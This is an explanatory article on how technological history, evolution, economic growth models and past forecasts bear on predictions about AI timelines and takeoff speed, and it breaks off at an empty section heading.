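# Technological history and past futurists' predictions as evidence about the future of AI

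## What does it mean to use the past as evidence about AI?

People who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from history. Some cite the emergence of human intelligence, the industrial revolution or the transistor as signs that AI will change the world fast. Others cite earlier futurists who promised too much. Most of these arguments concern the arrival and effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary.

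The past offers two kinds of evidence about AI. One is the history of technology and growth, such as how fast steam engines spread and how long chips kept improving. The other is the history of prediction, which covers what people expected and whether they were right, and helps mainly in judging how far to trust a forecaster or a method. Keeping the two separate is useful because technology can transform daily life over a century even if a futurist misdates every invention in it.

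### Forecasting from similar cases

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes assembling a team in the 1970s to write a textbook on decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of work, he asked everyone to write down how much longer the draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. Fox, whose own estimate had been as optimistic as the rest, recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and completed the book eight years later, but by then the education ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used the book.

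Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky named the two ways of thinking in this story the inside view and the outside view. The team took the inside view when it reasoned from the details of its own case, such as the number of chapters left and the time the first two had taken. Fox's second answer took the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out. The earlier teams formed a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to the present one to learn from. Their 40 percent failure rate was a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in that class. Kahneman advises starting from the base rate and then adjusting for what is special about the case. He calls the near-perfect accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke. An outside view gives a forecast that is only roughly right, and only if the forecaster has chosen the reference class well. Planners now use the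 procedure on real projects, and *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes an early application to a tram line in Edinburgh.

Unlike Fox, who could think of several finished textbooks, forecasters have no finished AGI to consider, so they look for similar technologies instead. Many economists class AI as a general-purpose technology, one that the whole economy uses and that prompts further inventions, as steam power, electricity and computing did. That class suggests gradual change. Other classes suggest far more abrupt change, so much of the forecast depends on which class the forecaster chooses.

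### When a precedent counts as evidence

A fact from the past supports a hypothesis only if the fact was more likely to occur with the hypothesis true than with it false. Probability theory puts this as a rule for updating odds:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the fact if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the fact if it is false)

Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance to the hypothesis that AI will transform society within twenty years. In other words, of 100 equally likely worlds, the hypothesis is true in 20 and false in 80. They then learn a fact that holds in 90 percent of each group. That leaves 18 worlds where the hypothesis is true and 72 where it is false, so the chance is still 18 out of 90, or 20 percent, however striking the fact may be. If the fact had held in only 30 percent of the worlds where the hypothesis is false, 24 of those would remain, and the chance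 would rise to 18 out of 42, or about 43 percent.

This step is easy to skip with the failed forecasts of human-level AI. Every forecast that set a date before today had to fail whether AGI is impossible or will arrive in 2040. The failures are therefore almost no evidence for one over the other, though they are a good reason to distrust the methods behind the forecasts.

Near-term evidence can do little to show which of two opposing views about AI is right, as two teams found in 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a rapid takeoff to superintelligence once AI systems automate AI research. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet and argues that its effects will spread gradually. Members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near term and found none.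 In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, they say they expect AI to reach or pass expert level on most existing benchmarks within a few years, so a new record on one of them is weak evidence for either side. Stronger evidence would be the development and deployment, within a decade, of AI that can do virtually everything top humans can. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed.

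Records of past predictions need to be checked for calibration, the match between stated confidence and results. Events given a 70 percent chance should happen about 70 percent of the time. If a method is too new to have a record, researchers can test it with a hindcast, in which they give it only the data up to a past date and compare its forecast with what followed. Both checks can mislead because of selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the cases we see are not a random draw. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) find a likely selection effect in the expert surveys behind *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the risks of advanced AI. About 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters themselves ran, and people who think AGI is a serious prospect were probably more willing to answer. A forecast can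 also be self-fulfilling, meaning that it helps bring about what it predicts because people act on it. Fisher and Severini suspect that this is true of AGI. They argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A prediction that comes true in this way is poor evidence that the original reasoning was sound.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

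Much of the evidence from technology consists of curves that track quantities such as chip density, machine speed, or compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system). Anyone who extrapolates, or extends a trend beyond the last data point, has to decide what kind of curve the data follow.

Exponential growth proceeds at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. The usual example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval, which Gordon Moore first put at one year and later at two. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the last. An S-curve starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a limit. In an epidemic, for example, cases multiply at first because each infected person infects others, but growth slows as fewer people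 remain who can be infected. *Predicting the ultimate outcome of the COVID-19 outbreak in Italy* (2020) models this with a growth rate that falls to zero as cases approach the limit.

The table gives invented values for a quantity that starts at 1. In the exponential column, the quantity doubles every year. In the hyperbolic column, each doubling takes about 5 percent less time than the one before. In the S-curve column, the quantity has a limit of 1,000.

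| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 103 | 60 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 67 million | 970 |
| 20 | about 1 million | no finite value | 999 |

(For year *t* the formulas are 2^t, (20 ÷ (20 − t))^13 and 1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 2^−t).)

For the first three years the columns stay within about 4 percent of one another, so an observer with ordinary measurement error could not tell which process was at work. By year 10 the hyperbolic value is sixteen times that of the S-curve. At year 20 the hyperbolic formula goes to infinity, which no real quantity can do, so a hyperbolic trend has to give way to something else before its end date. People have nonetheless extrapolated to such dates. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the doubling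 rate of coal extraction, concluded that technological progress would head straight for infinity by 2025 at the latest. None of the three smooth curves contains a discontinuity, a sudden advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate.

Better measurement does not necessarily help with forecasting. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) found in *Predictability* that nobody can predict with certainty when a spreading epidemic will reach its turning point, even from error-free artificial data.

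People have interpreted the best-known curve in AI forecasting in three different ways. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, keeps a running record called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It gives each AI system a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the system succeeds half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For systems released between 2019 and March 2025, METR's researchers found that an exponential curve, doubling about every seven months, fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. They rejected an S-curve because growth showed no sign of slowing. They added that small differences in the data lead to wildly different estimates of an S-curve's ceiling when only its left side is available.

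Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to data running to November 2025 and got a turning point of 6 June 2025, already in the past. They also built a model from two S-curves, one for the underlying language models and one for training them to reason step by step. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. They claimed only that the data could not rule out an end to progress. METR's early 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, prompted the opposite reading. *METR Time Horizons* reports that growth sped up from roughly threefold a year before 2024 to tenfold a year, but predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

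Later measurements fit the simple S-curve poorly. This type of curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after the supposed turning point, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling should be below five hours. But when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR would have had little reason to give that warning if progress had levelled off below five hours. The measurements do not fully test the model with two S-curves, because METR's plot ended that same month, before the projections were due to diverge in July.

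Time horizons are also an uneven measure of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but they found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. This makes going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains on the plot. Some apparent changes of pace may therefore come from the unit of measurement.

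### Transformationalists and skeptics

If the data fit several curves, something other than the data must explain which one people believe. Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, think it is mostly philosophy. They divide people in the debate into "transformationalists", who expect continued AI development to profoundly change society, and "skeptics", a looser group who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations.

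Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists regard the change as inevitable. Fisher and Severini put the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge in this group, along with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose "law of accelerating returns" joins the S-curves of successive technologies into one unending exponential. Bostrom is a weak transformationalist: he considers the change likely, provided that current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Weak skeptics are willing to make long-range forecasts but reach different conclusions. The physicist Theodore Modis, for instance, forecasts with S-curves where Kurzweil uses exponentials. Strong skeptics reject long-range forecasting itself. The philosopher Margaret Boden doubts that such predictions mean much, and the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his own estimate of AI's effects to ten years. The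 two strong positions are not exact opposites, because strong skeptics often claim only that nobody can know the outcome.

On this account, three questions divide the camps. The first is whether non-biological intelligence is possible and whether we could recognise it. The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn raised doubts about this decades ago. The second is whether prediction should use a time frame of ten years or a much longer history, which for Kurzweil begins with the Big Bang. The third is whether progress will accelerate, hold steady or stall. Fisher and Severini think this depends on how fast innovations multiply compared with the bottlenecks that hold them up. If innovations multiply faster, each makes the next one easier, leading to runaway growth. If the two keep pace, progress stays roughly steady, and if bottlenecks multiply faster, it stagnates.

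Fisher and Severini claim that none of the three questions can be settled by scientific proof, and that technical knowledge of AI therefore gives nobody special authority on them. They want historians, philosophers and political theorists in the debate. They also point out that a transformationalist needs a favourable answer to all three questions, while a skeptic needs to dispute only one. A strong transformationalist must also be certain of each answer.

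Parts of the dispute can be tested, and Fisher and Severini give an example. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 percent. By the time Fisher and Severini wrote, about 92 percent of Americans were online and the figure was still rising. Modis had called his forecast notional, but counting users was enough to refute it. Transformationalist forecasts can be tested the same way. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that progress on the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative measures ran at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. That is evidence against the scenario's timeline, but weaker evidence about where the trend leads, because either a slower takeoff or a coming plateau could have produced the same results in 2025.

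The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure how much such tests can settle. In the spring of 2023 it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of whom were forecasters with excellent track records. The groups spent eight weeks looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds about the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of that risk was 20 percent and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found should close only about 5 percent of the gap.

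Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100. The skeptics put the chance at 90 percent and the worried group at 88 percent. They differed more over the precedents they started from. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

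## What does the emergence of human intelligence show about AI?

Human intelligence is the only known case of general intelligence emerging, and people who forecast AI draw two independent arguments from it. The first is that human-level AI is feasible, because evolution produced human minds without foresight, and engineers, who can plan, should be able to build machines that match them. The second is that AI could improve quickly. Human brains differ only modestly from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans have been to the Moon, so a modest improvement in AI might also bring an enormous gain in ability.

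### If evolution could do it

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues from two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could produce it, people can too, before long. By "before long" he means within centuries, and he allows that a disaster or a decision to stop could prevent it. He finds the second premise plausible because evolution works without intelligence. A critic could reply that evolution needed a history too complex to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck.

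An example in nature can show that something is possible without showing how long it will take to copy. People had watched birds for thousands of years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. To help estimate when AI might match human intelligence, forecasters have tried to calculate how much computation was involved in evolving it.

### How much computation evolution used

Ajeya Cotra made a much-cited estimate in a 2020 report on when AI might transform the world. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation. Its unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication by a computer. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor of humans, over the whole history of nervous systems, was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose neurons do the equivalent of some 10,000 operations a second. She put the number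 of such animals alive at any moment at 10^21, and the time since the first neurons at roughly 10^16 seconds, which is several hundred million years. That gives

10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 operations

Seven billion people would add about 7 × 10^24 operations a second, nearly as many as all the worms, but the human population has been that large for far too short a time to change the total.

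Cotra used the figure as a generous upper bound. She thought there was about a 90 percent chance that this much computation or less would be enough to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020. One of her reasons was that AI had already matched some products of evolution with very little computation. AlphaStar, a 2019 system that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 operations to train, which is as many as evolution performed in a hundredth of a second at 10^25 operations a second.

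Sempere worried that the sum covers brains but leaves out their surroundings. Animals evolved in the real world, whereas a programmer repeating the process would have to simulate a world too. One reader of *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the AI might only need to play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt checked the figure another way, by converting the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun into computation at the efficiency of a human body or a human brain. The results were 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 operations, a little below Cotra's total. The agreement depends heavily on the conversion rate. At the best efficiency that physics allows, the same sunlight would power between ten thousand and a million times as many operations.

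In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made an earlier estimate based on insects. They started from 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each and multiplied by ten to cover other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Simulating a billion years of these neurons' activity in one year, they wrote, would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, depending on how much detail each neuron needs. Their least demanding neuron model actually gives a minimum of about 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16, and a century of hardware progress at the rate they cite would raise that only to about 10^31. Cotra's total, spread over a year, is about 3 × 10^33 operations a second, which is close to the low end of the corrected range.

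An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune defenses in the arms race with parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether cutting such waste would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25, and they doubted that the reduction would make a rerun of evolution feasible. Developers have not tried a rerun, and built the AI systems of 2026 with a tiny fraction of 10^41 operations, largely by training them on text that people had already written. This is better evidence that engineers can take shortcuts than any analogy with birds, although it leaves open how much more progress the shortcuts will allow.

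### Observers exist only where intelligence evolved

Both the general argument and the computation estimate assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom point out that human existence cannot confirm this. They compare the hypothesis that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with the hypothesis that it evolves on one such planet in 10^1000. Under either hypothesis, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where such intelligence evolved, so by the rule for updating odds, our living on one favours neither. If the second hypothesis were true, 10^41 operations would be enough for only one attempt, and a programmer would need to simulate vast numbers of planets to produce human-level intelligence.

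Whether the objection succeeds depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which is disputed. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all observers of some kind, such as evolved intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a person's existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist.

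Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Suppose you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. With SSA alone, you start by treating heads and tails as equally likely. Everyone in the heads world is in the first ten rooms, but only 1 percent of people in the tails world are, so you end up favouring heads by 100 to 1. With SIA, you start by favouring tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Your room number favours heads by the same ratio, so you end up at even odds.

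Under SSA, the fact that humans exist is no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Under SIA, it is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where it does contains 10^1000 times as many observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that a believer in SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve, even if all the ordinary evidence favoured the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one. Many people will take this as a reason to doubt SIA. The same principle implies that anyone who gives even the slightest chance to an infinite universe full of observers like us should be certain that it exists. A forecaster who finds these conclusions too strong has to rely on the biological evidence instead.

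### Evidence from other animals and from timing

Although observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestry, they need not find that it evolved in other lineages. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same ability, is therefore ordinary evidence even under SSA. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and ravens, which split from the human line about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive rivals to protect their food stores. Elephants split off about 100 million years ago and seem comparable to non-human apes in some respects.

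Unless these animals have a kind of mind that could never develop further, evolving a clever animal from a simple nervous system cannot have required astonishing luck. In slides on the subject, Shulman lists the remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from such animals, or the last stretch from crow or chimpanzee to human may be the hard part. Or the wormlike ancestor may already have had a rare kind of nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, which all its descendants inherited. The absence of a second technological species does not help much to decide between these, since the first to arrive tends to wipe out or crowd out its rivals.

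The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took more than four billion years to appear on Earth, close to the whole period for which the planet can support life. The pace of evolution has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, humans would probably have appeared earlier. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than planets stay habitable, so it never appears on most of them.

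This reasoning is less damaging to the feasibility argument than it sounds, because it also limits the number of obstacles. A step counts as hard if it would take longer, on average, than a planet's habitable lifetime. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* rises roughly as *t*^*n*, so the more steps there are, the later in the available time success tends to come. Earth has about a billion habitable years left, and humans appeared when about four-fifths of the time had gone. Among planets that succeed at all, the share that finish this early is about 0.8^*n*. For seven steps that is 21 percent, as the economist Robin Hanson calculated. For twenty it is about 1 percent, and for a hundred it is about one in five billion.

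Hanson also explained why the history of life cannot show how hard each step was. Suppose people have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the easiest lock takes a fraction of a minute on average while the hardest takes a hundred hours. Those who succeed will have spent about the same time, on average, on each difficult lock, however hard it is. By the same logic, the hard steps in a history that produced intelligent life lie hundreds of millions of years apart. Two of them are very unlikely to have fallen within the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged, so there was probably at most one in that period.

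The implications for AI also depend on where the hard steps in evolution were. If the improbable steps were the origin of life or of complex cells, AI engineers can ignore them, because computers need neither. Fossil and animal evidence counts against an extremely improbable step in the later evolution of brains, but it cannot rule out a single such step between apes and humans.

### From ape to human

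The human brain has roughly as many neurons as one would expect from enlarging a primate brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's laboratory dissolves brains into a uniform liquid and counts the cell nuclei. According to SAPIENS's *How Human Smarts Evolved*, she found that a human brain weighs about 1,500 grams and has about 86 billion neurons. A chimpanzee has about 28 billion, in a brain between a quarter and a third of the size. A human brain is 190 times as heavy as a marmoset's and has 134 times as many neurons. Rodent neurons grow larger as the brain does, so a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 35 kilograms.

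| Event | Years ago |
|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee lineages split | 6 to 8 million |
| *Homo erectus* appears | 1.9 million |
| *Homo sapiens* appears | about 300,000 |
| Farming begins | about 10,000 |
| Industry begins | about 200 |

Six million years is about 1 percent of the time since the first nervous systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could outgrow human control very quickly, emphasised this contrast. In *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines two observers discussing early humans before anyone has seen what intelligence can do. The sceptic argues that chimpanzees share 95 percent of the human genome and so should be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. The believer suspects that returns on better brains may be discontinuous, perhaps because learning in childhood compounds or because thinking doesn't work until every necessary part is present. In the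 discussion beneath the post, Yudkowsky conceded that this was a surface analogy that proved nothing. He meant it to show how absurd the truth would have sounded in advance.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) took the fossil record as evidence against the view that each step up in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. He thinks that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in the brain's algorithms, since evolution can enlarge an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if size had been enough. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had stopped being beneficial, each improvement in the algorithms would have led to a smaller brain that did the same work and used less energy. Brains instead grew about fourfold, so the returns on both intelligence and brain size must have stayed high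 as they grew.

Yudkowsky also pointed out the main difficulty with his comparison, which is that humans far outnumber chimpanzees and can pass on what they learn. The Moon landing depended on these advantages as well as on better brains, so it overstates what one better brain can do.

### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that humans pulled ahead quickly but denies that AI must do the same. Natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unmade for millions of years. Once such abilities began to help, progress was rapid because the easy gains were still available. AI developers try at every stage to make their systems more useful, so they should pick up the easy gains as they go, and progress should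 be much smoother. Christiano also notes that evolution cannot look ahead, and that it acts on individuals, who benefit far less from teaching the next generation than the group does.

Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes this argument and splits it into two questions. The first is whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, which Ngo gave a 50 percent probability. The second is whether people will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement to AI, which he gave 30 percent. A commenter on the Alignment Forum thought 50 percent was far too low, arguing that simple changes surely existed because humans evolved from apes in a short time. The commenter thought only the second question was worth debating.

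Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture. He gave 45 percent to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that evolution did not directly select for advanced culture. The first individuals to have language gain little from it, because language is useless without a listener and speakers may lie. But altruism faces similar problems and has still spread in many species, often starting among relatives. Ngo gave 15 percent to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for animals with weaker general abilities.

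The remaining 40 percent went to the idea that culture is of little use to an animal that cannot copy well. If each learner reproduces a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill survives for an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) generations. That average is 10 generations when *p* is 90 percent, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. A steady improvement in copying therefore abruptly increases how much culture a population can accumulate. If this explanation is right, a leap could occur even under constant selection for usefulness, which Christiano's argument rules out.

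As for developers, Ngo recalled that most of the field dismissed neural networks for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Modern developers also leave most of the design to a training process they do not understand well. They may reward whatever is easiest to measure and hope that broader skills follow, which is in effect how evolution worked. But Ngo agreed with Christiano that people can work around an AI system's weaknesses, so it can be useful without being good at every part of a job, whereas an animal has to be competent all round to survive. He added that even Christiano's gradual scenario is much faster than any mainstream view.

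### Brains or culture?

A third group thinks that comparing one human brain with one chimpanzee brain leaves out most of how humans became so capable. Young children do about as well as adult chimpanzees on many puzzles about space, quantity and cause, but they are much better at learning a solution from someone else. Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the great leap took place between early humans and people today, as language and technology built on each other over thousands of years. Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn physics as we do, but nobody could teach it to them. In his view, neither humans nor machines can repeat that leap, because humanity has already gone from having no science to having a great deal of it.

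The long delay before farming supports the cultural account. *Homo sapiens* had existed for about 290,000 of its 300,000 years before anyone farmed, so a modern brain was not enough to transform the world. This counts against any version of Yudkowsky's argument in which a better brain is sufficient by itself. The climate may have caused part of the delay, since farming began independently in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. The cultural account still involves a threshold. Chimpanzees also have traditions, but theirs have not built up in the same way, so something about human brains had to change before culture could accumulate.

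The delay does little to support or undermine Christiano's argument, which depends on evolution having neglected technological ability before humans appeared, not on what people did with that ability afterwards. The delay does fit his remark that humanity's rise was a by-product that natural selection never targeted.

The delay would also mean less for AI if machines think faster. Yudkowsky calculates that physics would allow a mind to run at least a million times faster than a human one. At that speed, 290,000 years of thinking would take about three and a half months, though crops and experiments would take as long as before. The cultural account also leaves out how easily AI systems can share knowledge. They can copy what they have learned without error, which no human teacher can do, so a society of them might accumulate knowledge faster than people have, even though the first step from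 zero has already happened. On the other hand, rival AI developers can often adopt each other's methods, whereas chimpanzees could not copy the first humans' advantage because they were a different species.

### What larger AI models have shown so far

AI developers have already run something like the experiment that the speed argument describes. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-2 had a year earlier, a far larger increase than that in brain size from chimpanzee to human. GPT-3 was much better, but its improvement still fit a trend. The time horizons that METR measures grew more than a thousandfold from 2019 to March 2025, following a steady exponential. Growth has been faster since 2024, but even that does not resemble a species suddenly acquiring abilities that its close relatives lack entirely.

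So far, the record favours Christiano over the simplest form of the chimpanzee argument. It also fits the cultural account, in which language models should improve steadily because they have had access to human culture from the start and have no untapped store of it left to draw on. The record is weaker evidence against the version Yudkowsky defends, in which the decisive gains come from better algorithms, and especially from AI systems improving their own. A trend in model size cannot test that claim. METR's tasks also measure work that takes hours, while building on one's own discoveries, the ability that set humans apart, takes months or years. Measuring the brains of human ancestors every hundred thousand years would also have shown fairly steady growth, but would have given little warning of farming or the Moon landing.

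## Does the industrial revolution make another jump in growth likely?

The industrial revolution is the best-documented case of economic growth speeding up. Around 1400, world output was growing by about 0.3 percent a year, enough to double in some 230 years. Shortly after 1900, growth passed 3 percent, enough to double output in 23 years. Farming had brought an earlier acceleration. If growth has jumped before, it could jump again, and people who expect this usually name AI as the cause.

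Two models of economic history turn the idea into a forecast. One divides history into a few phases, each with a steady growth rate much higher than the one before. The other treats history as a single process in which growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger.

### Hanson's growth phases

The economist Robin Hanson developed the model with separate phases in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which fitted exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so most of the figures come from the economist Brad De Long, who inferred them from population by assuming that people lived close to subsistence. Hanson revised the paper in 2000, and the version of the model he then preferred needed only three phases.

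| What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Output from hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Output from farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Output from industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

Hanson included brain size, which is not economic output, as the kind of growth that mattered before human economies existed. If another phase sped up growth by one of the factors in the table (246, 152 or 144), the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years (about 2,300 days) to 9, 15 or 16 days. Even at the slowest of these rates, the economy would grow more than a millionfold in a year. Hanson admitted that it was hard to see in detail how this could happen, but noted that computer hardware was already doubling every one to two years.

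The 6.3-year doubling time is the model's estimate, and the world economy has never grown that fast. Output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he explained the gap by saying that the world was still in a slow transition from farming to industry, with its midpoint in 2020. His formula implies that output would be doubling every 12 or 13 years by then, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

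A second version of the model fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. It adds up four exponential curves, one of which doubles every 58 years and fills the gap between farming and modern industry. This version gives a next doubling time of 18 days to four years. Hanson had expected one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a message he posted a few months before the paper's first version. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

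Hanson also ran a hindcast, using only the data up to 1900. The version with four curves predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold, because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060. He concluded that the model was worse at predicting dates than growth rates. Its forecasts for the next jump support this. If the industrial phase had ended after multiplying output as much as hunting or farming did, the jump would have come in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of measuring how long a phase lasts gave dates from 2067 to 2120.

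### Growth that speeds itself up

The rival model goes back to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. In this model, a larger population has more ideas, and better ideas, such as a new way of growing wheat, let the same land support more people. Ideas are especially powerful because everyone can use the same one at once, whereas only one farmer at a time can use a plough. Doubling the number of workers and tools doubles output, and doubling the stock of useful knowledge as well more than doubles it.

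David Roodman illustrates the result in an article for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. In his example, an economy with one unit each of labor, machinery, skills and technology produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four stocks. Twice the resources, used twice as effectively, produce four times the output. The economy can now invest four times as much, so each stock grows from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. In the next generation, each stock grows from 6 to 42, and output rises 49-fold.

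The same idea fits in one equation. If *Y* is output and *a* and *b* are constants, then

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by *Y* gives the growth rate, *g* = *aY*^*b*. Growth is exponential when *b* is zero and hyperbolic when *b* is above zero.

To see how long such growth can last, consider the quantity *Y*^(−*b*), which shrinks as output grows. Its rate of change is

−b × Y^(−b−1) × aY^(1+b) = −ab

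This is a constant, so the quantity falls in a straight line and reaches zero after *Y*₀^(−*b*) ÷ *ab* years, where *Y*₀ is output today. At that moment *Y* itself is infinite. Because today's growth rate *g*₀ equals *aY*₀^*b*, the expression simplifies to

years until infinite output = 1 ÷ (b × g₀)

If growth starts at 3 percent and *b* = 0.5, the first doubling takes 19.5 years, the second 13.8 and the third 9.8. Each takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 1 ÷ (0.03 × 0.5), or 67 years.

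Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a version of this equation to world output since 10,000 BCE. He added random shocks for events such as plagues and wars, and estimated *b* at about 0.55. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years. That is much sooner than in the example above because the model's growth rate is calculated from the size of the economy. For 2020 it predicted growth of about 7 percent, more than twice the usual rate. With 7 percent growth, the formula gives 26 years until infinite output, while 3 percent gives 61 years, or about 2080.

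In the model, the chance of never reaching infinity is also one in 10^69. This assumes that the equation holds forever, which nobody believes. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a similar curve for world population and announced, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since halved.

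The equation fails near the date when it predicts infinite output, partly because it assumes that inventions arrive in infinitely small steps and spread instantly, whereas steam and electricity took decades to spread. It also leaves out energy and natural resources. When Roodman added resources that the economy could use up, output in the model rose sharply and then collapsed. He interprets the predicted infinity as a sign that growth is unstable, and that output could become very large, or crash, before the equation stops applying.

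### Why growth stopped accelerating

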